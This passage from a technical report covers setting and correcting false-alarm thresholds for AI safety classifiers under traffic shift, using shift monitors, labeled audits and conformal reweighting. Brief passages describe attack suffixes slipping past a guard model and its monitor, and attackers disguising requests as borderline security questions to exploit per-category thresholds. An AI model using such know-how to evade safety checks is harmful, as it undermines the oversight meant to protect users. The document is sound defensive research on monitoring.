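To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest KS statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile. A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift triggered no alarm. The monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%). With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 40 prompts after the shift began.

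The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream. All 106 failures were false alarms, raised either too early or on the matching stream. But traffic in the experiment changed all at once from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, which is much easier to detect than a rise in borderline prompts from 5% to 20%. Leong points out that the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy.

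The software cut long test texts to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 multi-turn examples. The streams used to set the threshold also overlapped with those used to check it, so the false-alarm rates of 2.0% to 9.5% for the four classifiers are less reliable. The results come from a revised version of the paper, for which Leong fixed two code errors and repeated all 800 runs.

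When Leong streamed 22 attack prompts whose suffixes had fooled one of the classifiers, the same monitor, running on that classifier's scores, missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

Leong also simulated streams in which a constant share of the prompts were shifted. The KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect at least 80% of the streams, while a CUSUM chart needed only 4% and took about 930 prompts. Both methods would probably do worse in real use, because the simulation drew its scores from a bell curve and started each method at the exact moment of the shift.

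#### False alarms on varied benign traffic

Leong's original reference prompts all came from one dataset, WildGuardMix. Leong then mixed in general assistant requests, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, and scored all the prompts with one classifier. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, even though the traffic contained no harmful shift.

A shift monitor's alarm threshold is also a quantile measured on a particular mix of prompts, so it can be wrong for a different mix, just like the threshold it is meant to protect. The remedy for both is to recalibrate on a representative sample, which lowered the alarm's false-alarm rate to 2.6%.

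Real traffic could be even harder to monitor than Leong's test traffic, which excluded prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing. The remaining prompts were still different enough to trigger alarms. The evidence on CUSUM is contradictory. On the varied traffic, its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another, and Leong did not find out why. The next section covers Leong's attempt to correct for shifts by reweighting.

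### Labeled audits

An audit is the only one of these checks that measures error rates directly. The developer draws random prompts from live traffic, has people label them, and compares the labels with the detector's decisions. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

prompts. Estimating an FPR of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 benign prompts. For an FPR of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05 points, it takes about 15,400, of which only about 15 are false alarms.

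Reviewers need to read only the flagged prompts, not all 15,400. When harmful prompts are rare, almost every unflagged prompt is benign, so the developer can count all the unflagged prompts as benign with very little error. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a TPR of 90%, reviewers would read about 15 false alarms and 14 correct flags.

Labeling only the flagged prompts isn't enough to estimate the TPR, because the harmful prompts that the detector missed are among the unflagged ones. A random sample of 100,000 prompts at 0.1% prevalence contains about 100 harmful ones. If the detector flags 90 of these, the margin of error on the TPR is still about 6 percentage points.

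Small labeling errors can badly distort such an estimate. Suppose reviewers find all 100 harmful prompts but also mark 0.1% of the 100,000 benign ones as harmful. This adds 100 prompts to the "harmful" group. The detector will have flagged very few of these, so its apparent TPR falls from 90% to about 46%. A second reviewer should therefore check every prompt the first one marks as harmful.

#### Reviewing only the flagged prompts

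Many teams review only flagged prompts, because those are already in a queue. The resulting labels give a good estimate of precision and, as shown above, of the FPR. But they include no missed harmful prompts, so a TPR calculated from them is always 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which occurs when only patients who test positive receive the definitive examination.

The bias can also perpetuate itself if the developer uses these labels to retrain the detector or reset its threshold, because the kinds of attack the detector misses never enter the data. A fall in confirmed attacks could then mean either that there are fewer attacks or that attackers have found a way around the detector.

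#### Sampling some prompts more heavily

Stratified sampling makes audits cheaper by labeling more of the prompts that are likely to matter. The developer divides traffic into bands, labels a different fraction of each, and gives each labeled prompt a weight equal to the number of prompts it represents. If a band contains *N_h* prompts and reviewers find *y_h* harmful ones among the *n_h* they label, the estimated total is

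$$\hat{H} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,y_h$$

This invented example has a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and three bands of scores.

| Score | Prompts | Harmful prompts | Prompts labeled | Weight | Harmful prompts expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 10,700 | 900 | 1,000 | 10.7 | 84 |
| Just below | 40,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Far below | 949,300 | 20 | 2,000 | 475 | 0.04 |

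A typical audit would find 84, 4 and 0 harmful prompts. The weighted total is about 979, and the estimated TPR is 92%, close to the true 90%. The audit takes 5,000 labels instead of 100,000.

The audit is weakest in the lowest band. Finding no harmful prompts among 2,000 sampled is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, about 1,400 harmful prompts would be missed and the TPR would be only 37%. About one audit in 24 would include one of the band's 20 harmful prompts, which would count as 475 and lower the estimated TPR to 62%.

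Dividing traffic by the detector's own score works best if most of its misses fall just below the threshold. The developer can look for lower-scoring misses by adding bands based on a different signal, such as a second detector, user reports or a novelty score.

### Separating the mix from the rates

Once an audit shows that the FPR has changed, the developer needs to know whether the cause is the mix or the rates within categories. The Kitagawa decomposition, named after the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, splits the change in two. With *q_k* for a category's share of benign traffic and a prime for the new values:

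$$\Delta\text{FPR} = \sum_k (q'_k - q_k)\,\frac{\text{FPR}_k + \text{FPR}'_k}{2} + \sum_k (\text{FPR}'_k - \text{FPR}_k)\,\frac{q_k + q'_k}{2}$$

The first sum is the part due to the mix, and the second is the part due to rates within categories. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses the same formula to separate changes in mothers' ages and in the share of multiple births from changes in risk within each group.

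The table applies it to the illustration in which borderline prompts become more common and also start to include long log files.

| Category | Share of benign traffic | FPR | Points due to the mix | Points due to rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80% → 50% | 0.2% → 0.2% | −0.060 | 0 |
| Coding | 15% → 30% | 0.5% → 0.5% | +0.075 | 0 |
| Borderline | 5% → 20% | 15% → 20% | +2.625 | +0.625 |
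| All | | 0.985% → 4.25% | +2.640 | +0.625 |

An earlier section split the same increase into 2.265 points for the mix and 1 point for the rates. The two splits differ because 0.75 points come from the category growing and getting worse at the same time. The earlier formula assigns all of this to the rates, while Kitagawa's divides it equally between the mix and the rates. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* notes that Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which reports the interaction separately. The earlier figure of 2.265 points is still the right measure of how much of the increase could be reproduced by reweighting the old prompts.

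The decomposition is also worth calculating when the overall FPR hasn't changed. Suppose that general chat grows from 70% to 90% of benign traffic and its FPR rises from 0.4% to 0.8%, while medical questions shrink from 30% to 10% and their FPR rises from 2.4% to 2.8%. The overall FPR is 1% before and after, because the shift toward general chat lowers it by 0.4 percentage points and the higher FPRs within each group raise it by the same amount. Benign prompts in both groups are now more likely to be flagged, even though the total is the same.

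These calculations require a separate FPR for every category, which takes many labels. With 500 labeled borderline prompts from each period, the rise from 15% to 20% has a margin of error of 4.7 points, nearly as large as the rise. A random sample of 500 prompts from the old traffic would contain only about 25 borderline ones, so the developer should sample each category separately.

### A decomposition without fixed categories

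Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, replace the categories with a domain classifier. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether people have a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method divides such a drop into three parts:

- the effect of having more of the familiar cases that the model finds hard
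- the effect of a changed relationship between inputs and correct answers, among cases common in both places
- the effect of cases that were rare or absent in the original data.

To compare like with like, the method weights both samples toward the cases they share. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the old and new densities of input *x*, the shared distribution is

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

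When the samples are the same size, this means weighting each old case by the domain classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old. A case that could only have come from one sample gets a weight near zero.

A fixed detector always gives the same text the same score, so if the input features describe the full text and the labeling policy stays the same, the middle part is zero and every change looks like a change in inputs. The method also works with coarser features. If the only feature is the category, the middle part measures the change in rates within categories. In the log-file example, the three parts are 0.60, 0.45 and 2.21 points. The middle part is smaller than Kitagawa's 0.625 because borderline prompts have a smaller weight in the shared distribution.

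The method still needs labels from both samples. It also needs enough overlap between them, so it would work poorly for comparing live traffic with a benchmark whose prompts a classifier can almost always identify.

### When nobody may read the prompts

Some companies promise customers that no employee will read their prompts, which rules out an ordinary audit. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests whether a second model can estimate when a guard model's decisions are wrong. The second model sees the prompt and the guard's decision but is trained only on labeled public data. The paper uses 13 public datasets and holds out each one in turn, so the second model is always tested on a dataset it was not trained on.

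The best second model correctly judged whether Granite Guardian's decisions were right 84% of the time, compared with an average of 58% for trusting every decision. The corresponding figures were 79% and 68% for Qwen3Guard, and 83% and 69% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The best results came from GPT-5.4, which is much larger than any of the guards, so part of the gain may come from asking a stronger model to judge the same prompt.

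Stricter privacy rules also forbid other models from reading the text. For this case, the researchers replaced each prompt with a noisy 3,072-bit string that preserves some of its meaning. The gains almost disappeared, at +0.9, −0.5 and +3.1 percentage points for the three guards.

Even the better results are far too imprecise to measure a low FPR. On Granite Guardian, the best second model caught 72% of wrong decisions. If such a model also flags 5% of correct decisions, and 1% of the guard's decisions in live traffic are wrong, the second model will flag 5.7% of all decisions as wrong. The Rogan–Gladen formula could correct this if the developer knew the second model's error rates on live traffic, but measuring them requires the human labels that the privacy rules forbid.

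## How can a threshold be corrected when the new mix can be estimated?

A developer who knows the new category shares can reweight the old calibration prompts to match them and choose the threshold again. This corrects for a composition shift, but the new threshold may depend on very few prompts. It will still be wrong if the prompts within the categories have changed.

### Reweighting by category

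Epidemiologists who compare death rates in two countries with different age structures apply each country's rate at each age to one common population. They call this direct standardization. A developer can do the same with false alarms, taking each category's FPR from the calibration set and its share from deployment traffic:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{new}}(\tau) = \sum_k q'_k\,\text{FPR}_k(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i > \tau\}, \qquad w_i = \frac{q'_{k(i)}}{q_{k(i)}}$$

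Here *k(i)* is the category of calibration prompt *i*, and *w_i* is its importance weight, the category's new share divided by its old one.

In the three-category illustration, the shares of general, coding and borderline prompts moved from 80/15/5 to 50/30/20, so their weights are 0.625, 2 and 4. The developer raises the threshold until the weighted share of prompts above it is about 1%. The rates at the new threshold are also invented.

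| Category | Weight | FPR at old threshold | FPR at new threshold | Contribution to new FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.625 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| Coding | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.030% |
| Borderline | 4 | 15% | 4.6% | 0.920% |
| All benign prompts, new mix | | 3.25% | 0.975% | 0.975% |

A higher threshold also misses more attacks. Suppose the TPR falls from 90% to 70%. In a million prompts of which 1,000 are harmful, false alarms drop from about 32,500 to 9,700, but the detector catches 700 harmful prompts instead of 900. Precision rises from 2.7% to 6.7%. Reweighting lets the developer find the 1% threshold, but it doesn't improve the detector's ability to separate attacks from borderline questions.

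The developer can estimate the new shares by running a topic classifier on unlabeled traffic. The formula uses shares of benign traffic, but the shares of all traffic are nearly the same if only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Errors in the estimated shares lead to errors in the threshold. For example, a developer who wrongly estimated that 15% of traffic was borderline and 55% was general would set the threshold too low and get an FPR of about 1.3% instead of 1%.

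### How many prompts the new threshold depends on

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 benign prompts, only 50 of them borderline. After reweighting, each borderline prompt counts for 0.4% of the total (20% divided by 50), compared with 0.06% for a general prompt. Two borderline prompts above the threshold use 0.8 percentage points of the 1% budget, and a third would exceed it. Replacing one or two prompts could therefore shift the threshold noticeably.

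Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measure this loss of precision with a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,712.5, so the effective sample size is 584. By this estimate, the reweighted set gives about as much information as 584 prompts drawn directly from the new traffic.

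That figure is too optimistic because it ignores which prompts cause the false alarms. Almost all are borderline prompts, which are the scarcest in the calibration set and have the largest weight. The standard error of the reweighted FPR is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a random sample of 584 live prompts. The 1,000 old prompts therefore estimate the FPR only about as precisely as 270 random live prompts would. The easiest remedy is to collect more borderline prompts. Adding 450 would cut the standard error to about 0.2 points.

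Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, prove a guarantee for this kind of reweighting. If the prompts within each category come from the same distribution before and after the shift, the chance that a new benign prompt scores above the threshold is at most

$$\alpha + \max_k \frac{q'_k}{n_k}$$

where *n_k* is the number of calibration prompts in category *k*. The borderline category gives the largest ratio, 0.4 percentage points, so the limit in the example is 1.4%. Estimating the shares from *m* unlabeled live prompts adds at most 1/(*m* + 1), or about 0.1 points if *m* is 1,000. Like the ordinary conformal guarantee, this one averages over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set can end up above the limit.

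One small group can be enough to make the method miss its error target. In a simulation with a 20% target, Bhattacharyya and Barber gave one group a single example and the others 100 each. When there were few groups, the method missed its target by about as much as when every group had a single example. They chose the distributions to produce this worst case, in which the small group's scores lie near the threshold, and they expect the error in typical problems to depend more on the average group size. A safety detector may be closer to the worst case than most applications, because borderline prompts are scarce and score near the threshold.

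### Weighted conformal prediction

Category reweighting is a special case of weighted conformal prediction, which allows every prompt its own weight. Tibshirani and colleagues define the weight as a ratio of densities, *w(x)* = *q(x)*/*p(x)*, where *p* describes the calibration inputs and *q* the deployment inputs. For a new prompt *x*, the threshold is a weighted quantile of the calibration scores:

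$$\tau(x) = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w(x_i)}{W + w(x)}\,\delta_{s_i} + \frac{w(x)}{W + w(x)}\,\delta_{\infty}\right), \qquad W = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)$$

Each δ marks the single point where a probability is placed. The last term treats the new prompt's unknown score as infinitely high, which is the weighted version of the finite-sample correction. If all weights are equal, the formula reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

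The threshold now depends slightly on the new prompt, because a kind of prompt that was rare in the calibration set puts more probability at infinity. In the three-category example, that probability is 0.4% for a borderline prompt and 0.06% for a general one. If the highest calibration scores all belong to borderline prompts, the threshold is the second-highest score for a new borderline prompt and the third-highest for a new general one.

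With these thresholds, a new benign prompt has at most a probability α of being a false alarm, under three conditions:

- The developer knows the weights, at least up to a constant factor.
- The two distributions overlap, so that any kind of prompt that occurs in deployment could also have occurred in the calibration data.
- The same text has the same probability of being harmful in both settings.

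The last condition, which defines covariate shift, lets a developer calculate weights from unlabeled traffic. If the labeling rules stay the same, the ratio for all prompts is proportional to the ratio for benign prompts, and the constant cancels. The condition fails if, for example, a policy change makes some security questions violations. The developer also has to compare live traffic with the whole labeled pool from which the benign calibration prompts came. Comparing it with only the benign prompts would give extra weight to those that resemble attacks, making the threshold too high.

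The harmful prompts in the pool help to estimate the weights, but the quantile should use only the benign ones. *KMM-CP* (2026) describes a version of weighted conformal prediction like this, which normalizes the weights and calculates the quantile within a single class, and applies it to predicting the toxicity and activity of chemical compounds.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They created a shift by resampling the test data, and aimed for prediction intervals that miss the true value 10% of the time. After the shift, ordinary conformal intervals missed it 17.8% of the time, while intervals using the exact weights missed it 9.2% of the time.

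They also estimated the weights using a domain classifier, the kind of model described in the previous section. If the classifier gives input *x* a probability *p̂(x)* of coming from the new data, the estimated weight is

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{\hat p(x)}{1 - \hat p(x)}$$

Both logistic regression and random forests gave a miss rate of 9.0%. But the conditions were favorable, since there were only five variables and the shift had exactly the mathematical form that logistic regression assumes. Random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

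The weights are much harder to estimate for text, because an embedding can have thousands of dimensions. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the method requires the user to know a high-dimensional ratio exactly or approximate it well. Bhattacharyya and Barber cite a general bound under which the error rate can rise by up to half the average absolute error in the weights. For the developer who mistook a borderline share of 20% for 15%, this bound allows an increase of 5 percentage points, although the actual increase was about 0.3 points. With a 1% target, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 6%, which is of little use.

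*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers label shift, where the weight depends on an example's label instead of its content. All benign prompts then have the same weight, so a threshold set on benign prompts alone needs no correction.

### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

A developer who blocks prompts above a certain probability of harm does need a correction when prevalence changes. The adjustment of the odds given earlier is easiest to apply as an addition on the log scale:

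$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A detector calibrated on a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful might give a prompt a score of 0.9, which is log odds of 2.20. If 0.1% of deployment traffic is harmful, the correction subtracts 6.91 from the log odds, which leaves −4.71, or a probability of about 0.9%.

To block only prompts with at least a 70% probability of harm, the developer would need a cut-off of about 0.9996 on the original scale. Very small errors matter in this range, because an original score of 0.999 now corresponds to a probability of only 50%. A benchmark with a few thousand prompts has too few benign examples to show whether a detector is accurate at such extreme scores.

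A single correction for all traffic isn't enough if the prevalence of harmful prompts differs between categories. In an earlier example, 1% of security and medical prompts were harmful, compared with 0.05% of all others. If half the benchmark prompts in every category were harmful, a score of 0.9 would mean an 8.3% probability that a security or medical prompt was harmful, and a 0.45% probability for any other prompt.

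### Estimating prevalence without labels

The correction requires the new prevalence, which a developer may not know. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from unlabeled data with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which repeats two steps:

1. Correct every live prompt's score using the current estimate of prevalence, starting with the old prevalence.
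2. Average the corrected scores, and use the average as the next estimate.

Suppose a detector gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, which are calibrated on a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful. It then gives 0.9 to 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign ones. If 10% of live prompts are harmful, 18% of live prompts score 0.9, and the uncorrected scores average 24%, which is the first estimate of the harmful share. Correcting the scores for that estimate and averaging them again gives 16%. Further repeats give 13%, then 12%, and the estimates settle at the correct value of 10%.

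Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the classifier's decisions instead of its probabilities. Their method, black-box shift estimation, solves a set of equations:

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y \mid y)\, q(y)$$

The left side is how often the classifier outputs each label in live traffic. The labeled calibration set gives *p(ŷ | y)*, how often the classifier outputs label *ŷ* when the true label is *y*. The unknown is *q(y)*, the new share of each label. With only two labels, harmful and benign, the solution is the Rogan–Gladen formula, applied to the classifier instead of the grader.

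Black-box shift estimation works even if the scores are badly calibrated. However, every label that occurs in live traffic must appear in the calibration set, and the classifier must be able to distinguish the labels. If a detector flags harmful and benign prompts at the same rate, its overall flag rate contains no information about prevalence and the equations have no unique solution. If it distinguishes them only slightly, small sampling errors produce large errors in the estimate.

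#### When the estimates fail

EM depends on accurate probabilities. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with equal class sizes, then applied it to new data with different proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the method based on the classifier's decisions. The EM estimates were biased toward the 50% share in the training data. On a set of diabetes cases with a true share of 20%, the estimate was 24.8% with EM and 31.3% with the other method.

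These errors did little damage in the original experiments. Correcting the diabetes predictions with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% reached using the true share. But an error of 5 percentage points would be a serious problem for a safety detector if the true prevalence were 0.1%.

The choice of calibration method can add to the error. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that after temperature scaling, an image classifier's average prediction for each class still differed systematically from the true share, even on new data from the same distribution. EM would then estimate a shift where there was none. Adding a constant for each class reduced the bias. For a detector with two labels, this amounts to Platt scaling, whose second parameter *b* has the same effect.

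Sampling error makes a low prevalence hard to estimate, even with an unbiased method. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and a developer measures an FPR of about 1% on 1,000 benign prompts, the standard error of that FPR is about 0.3 percentage points. With a TPR of 90%, black-box shift estimation then gives a prevalence estimate with a standard error of about 0.35 points, more than three times the true value. Estimating the prevalence to within half of its value would take roughly 190,000 benign calibration prompts. Having people label a sample of the flagged prompts, as in the audits described earlier, would usually be much cheaper.

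Both methods also assume that harmful and benign prompts each look the same as before. In the three-category illustration, the new benign mix raises the flag rate as much as an increase in prevalence from 0.1% to 2.6% would. A developer who applied black-box shift estimation with the old FPR would therefore estimate a prevalence of 2.6%. The log-odds correction would then turn a score of 0.9 into a probability of about 20% instead of 0.9%.

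*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* addresses this kind of failure by dividing each class into several unknown subclasses and assuming that only their shares change. Its algorithm estimates the new shares from unlabeled data. General, coding and borderline prompts could be subclasses of the benign class.

If the developer already has a topic classifier, a simpler option is to estimate prevalence separately in each category. This removes the error caused by the changed mix but makes the estimates even noisier. With 50 borderline calibration prompts and an FPR of 15%, the standard error of the estimated prevalence among borderline prompts is nearly 7 percentage points.

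### Estimated weights on safety classifiers

Leong tried to correct for shifts by estimating weights from the embeddings of the four safety classifiers in the monitoring experiment. Leong used a logistic domain classifier to compare 300 harmless calibration prompts with shifted prompts, which were real jailbreaks, paraphrased harmful requests, or attacks with computer-generated suffixes. Each weight was limited to between 0.1 and 10.

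For three of the four safety classifiers, the correction barely changed the threshold under any of the three kinds of shift. The domain classifier separated the calibration prompts from the new data perfectly and gave every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of belonging to the new data. All 300 weights therefore fell to the minimum of 0.1, and equal weights have no effect on a quantile.

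A developer could easily miss this failure because the usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, and 300 equal weights give the highest possible value, 300.

For each prompt, conformal prediction outputs a set containing one, both or neither of the labels "harmful" and "harmless". Leong measured success by coverage, the share of prompts whose set contains the true label, with a target of 90%. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights prevented the collapse for two of the three classifiers on real jailbreaks. Leong did not measure the effect of this reduction on coverage for any other shift.

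| Classifier | Original dimensions | Coverage without reweighting | Coverage with weights from 32 dimensions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4,096 | 55.5% | 88.5% | 19.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 3,584 | 69.0% | 89.5% | 85.0 |

The reduction used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma with 64 dimensions and for both classifiers with 128.

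These gains are weak evidence that reweighting can correct a threshold. All the calibration prompts were harmless and Leong labeled all the shifted prompts harmful, so the experiment changed the labels along with the text, as Leong acknowledges. Weighted conformal prediction gives no guarantee in that situation. Leong also didn't measure how often the prediction sets contained both labels. Such a set always contains the correct label, so a method can reach high coverage by returning both labels for many prompts. An effective sample size of about 20 would also be too small for a 1% FPR target, which needs at least 99 equally weighted prompts.

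Some of the small gains after a collapse came from how the formula weights the new prompt. Leong gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1, while each of the 300 calibration prompts had a weight of 0.1, for a total of 30. The formula places the new prompt's weight at infinity, so about 3% of the distribution sat there, which raised the threshold and let more labels into the prediction sets. This probably explains at least part of a 10-point rise in coverage for Llama Guard on prompts with attack suffixes.

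The fourth classifier, a version of DeBERTa, did not collapse completely. Reweighting raised its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% on paraphrased requests, but by only 2 percentage points on prompts with attack suffixes.

Leong also ran a check without any shift by randomly splitting harmless prompts into two groups. With embeddings from Text-Moderation, one of the classifiers whose weights had collapsed, the domain classifier got 94% of its training examples right but had an AUROC of only 0.53 on new ones. It had memorized the training examples, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum even though the two groups had the same distribution. A developer should therefore fit the domain classifier on one part of the data and calculate the weights on another.

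### Coarse categories or embeddings

Embedding-based weights can reflect differences in length, language or style that a list of topics leaves out. With only three categories, a developer can estimate the weights quite accurately from a few thousand live prompts.

According to Tibshirani and colleagues, the simpler choice is valid when a shift changes only a low-dimensional variable, such as a group, and the other features have the same distribution within each group. The correct weight then depends on the group alone, and estimating a high-dimensional ratio would add noise for no benefit. In one of their examples, a hospital gives another hospital most characteristics of each patient but reports only the overall share of patients with one sensitive trait. That share is enough to calculate the weights. A company could give a detector's supplier even less, only the share of its prompts in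 each category, because resetting the threshold by category doesn't require the prompts themselves.

Coarse categories hide changes within a category. Suppose 10% of the borderline calibration prompts are long log files, and the new threshold flags 10% of log files and 4% of other borderline prompts. The weighted average is the 4.6% in the table. If log files grow to 40% of borderline traffic, the overall FPR is about 1.3%, but the reweighted estimate stays at 0.975%.

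Making log files a separate category would capture this change, but the calibration set contains only five. Those five would have to represent 8% of live traffic, so each would count for 1.6% of the weighted total. One log file above the threshold would exceed the 1% budget, so the highest-scoring of the five could determine the threshold for all users. The effective sample size would also fall from 584 to 398.

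Splitting a category helps only if the detector's FPR differs between the parts and each part has enough calibration prompts. For example, splitting general chat into cooking and travel would add noise without improving the threshold if the detector rarely flags either.

### Categories missing from the calibration set

Weighting changes how much each prompt in the calibration set counts, so it can't correct for a type of prompt that the set lacks. If the set contains no emails, as in the earlier experiment with prompt-injection detectors, their weight would be their share of live prompts divided by zero, which is undefined.

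A missing category's share of benign traffic limits how far off the estimated false positive rate (FPR) can be. If the category makes up 10% of benign traffic and the FPR on the rest is 1%, the overall FPR is between 0.9% and 10.9%.

Bhattacharyya and Barber handle missing groups by treating their scores as infinitely high. This preserves the guarantee, but once a missing category exceeds 1% of traffic, a 1% target makes the threshold infinite and the detector flags nothing. The developer can at least see clearly from this that they need to collect data. With embedding-based weights, they get no such warning if they just normalize the weights to add up to 1, because all the weight then goes to the existing prompts.

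If a domain classifier separates live prompts from calibration prompts almost perfectly on held-out data, the two sets hardly overlap. This is likely when the calibration prompts come from benchmarks.

### When to calibrate on live traffic instead

A random sample of live traffic already has the right mix, including new categories and changes within old ones, so it needs no weights. In the example, about 270 fresh benign prompts would estimate the FPR as precisely as the 1,000 reweighted ones, and 1,000 fresh prompts would halve the standard error to about 0.3 points. As in an audit, people need to read only the few prompts that score near or above the likely threshold. The developer should then measure the FPR on other live prompts, as Tehabsim and colleagues did with separate parts of the ToxicChat data.

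Reweighting is more useful when live prompts don't exist yet or nobody is allowed to read them. Before a launch in a new market, for example, a developer can calculate a threshold for each of several plausible mixes. Reweighting also suits predictable changes, such as those between weekdays and weekends, when the categories stay the same and there is no time to label a new sample.

The two approaches also work well together. The developer can keep the old prompts for categories that haven't changed and collect live prompts for those that are growing, new or often wrongly flagged. In the example, adding 450 borderline prompts improves the threshold more than replacing all 1,000 calibration prompts with a new random sample. If the added prompts come from live traffic, the developer can also use them to check whether borderline prompts still get the same scores.

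## Can thresholds be set to hold when the new mix is unknown?

Thresholds can be set to limit false positives under an unknown mix if the developer can name the categories in advance and has enough benign prompts from each. A detector that stays within its false-positive limit in every category also stays within it for any mix of those categories. No method here guarantees that the detector will still catch attacks.

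### A separate threshold for each category

A developer can apply the quantile rule within each category *k* and give it its own threshold τ*_k*. If the FPR is at most α in every category, then for any new shares *q′_k*

$$\text{FPR}' = \sum_k q'_k\,\text{FPR}_k(\tau_k) \le \sum_k q'_k\,\alpha = \alpha$$

because the shares add up to 1. The developer never has to estimate them.

Mondrian conformal prediction is split conformal prediction carried out separately in each category, so a 1% target requires at least 99 benign prompts in every category. The calibration set in the three-category illustration has 800 general, 150 coding and 50 borderline prompts. The general threshold is the 793rd-lowest of 800 scores, and the coding threshold is the highest of 150. The borderline threshold is infinite because 50 prompts are too few. The guarantee still holds for borderline prompts, but only because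 the detector would never flag one, so it gives no protection in that category.

The guarantee is also only an average over possible calibration sets, so a category calibrated on the minimum of 99 prompts still has a 14% chance of a true FPR above 2%. A developer who used 44 categories, as SORRY-Bench does, should expect about six to exceed 2%. With 1,000 prompts per category, the chance for each category is well under 1%.

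The system must also assign each live prompt to a category, and its topic classifier will make mistakes. The developer should therefore group the calibration prompts by the classifier's output, so that the guarantee applies to the groups the system uses. The guarantee can still fail if mislabeled prompts become a larger share of a group. Suppose the classifier labels a tenth of borderline prompts as general, and the general threshold flags 25% of those mislabeled prompts. If borderline prompts grow from 5% to 20% of benign traffic and general prompts fall from 80% to 50%, the FPR in the "general" group rises from 1% to about 1.8%.

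Attackers can exploit the differences between thresholds. Borderline prompts need a high threshold, so someone who wants help breaking into a network has a reason to present the request as a security professional's question.

### One threshold for the worst category

The developer can avoid run-time labels by using the highest of the category thresholds for every prompt. This also keeps the FPR within budget for any mix, but it catches fewer attacks. The table adds more invented numbers to the three-category illustration, on the assumption that attacks score alike in every category.

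| Threshold | FPR, general | FPR, coding | FPR, borderline | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set on the old mix | 0.2% | 0.5% | 15% | 90% |
| Reweighted to the new mix | 0.05% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 70% |
| Worst category | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1% | 45% |
| Separate for each category | 1% | 1% | 1% | 95% of general, 92% of coding, 45% of borderline |

With the worst-category threshold, the overall FPR under the new mix is about 0.2%, well below the 1% limit. The developer accepts lower detection in every category to protect against a mix made up entirely of borderline prompts.

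Separate thresholds are never higher than the single worst-category threshold, so they catch every attack that the single threshold catches. If half of all attacks look general and half look borderline, separate thresholds catch 70%. If every attacker learns to pose as a borderline user without changing the attack's score, the separate thresholds catch 45%, the same as the single threshold. The main reason to prefer the single threshold is therefore that the developer can't label categories reliably at run time.

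### Overlapping groups and families of shifts

Mondrian categories may not overlap, but a prompt can be in Spanish, about medicine and very long. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a method that allows overlapping groups. The threshold becomes a function of the prompt, such as a sum of one adjustment for each group it belongs to:

$$g(x) = \sum_G \beta_G\,\mathbf{1}\{x \in G\}$$

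The method fits the adjustments by quantile regression, which minimizes the "pinball" loss

$$\ell(g, s) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(s-g) & \text{if } s \ge g \\ \alpha\,(g-s) & \text{if } s < g \end{cases}$$

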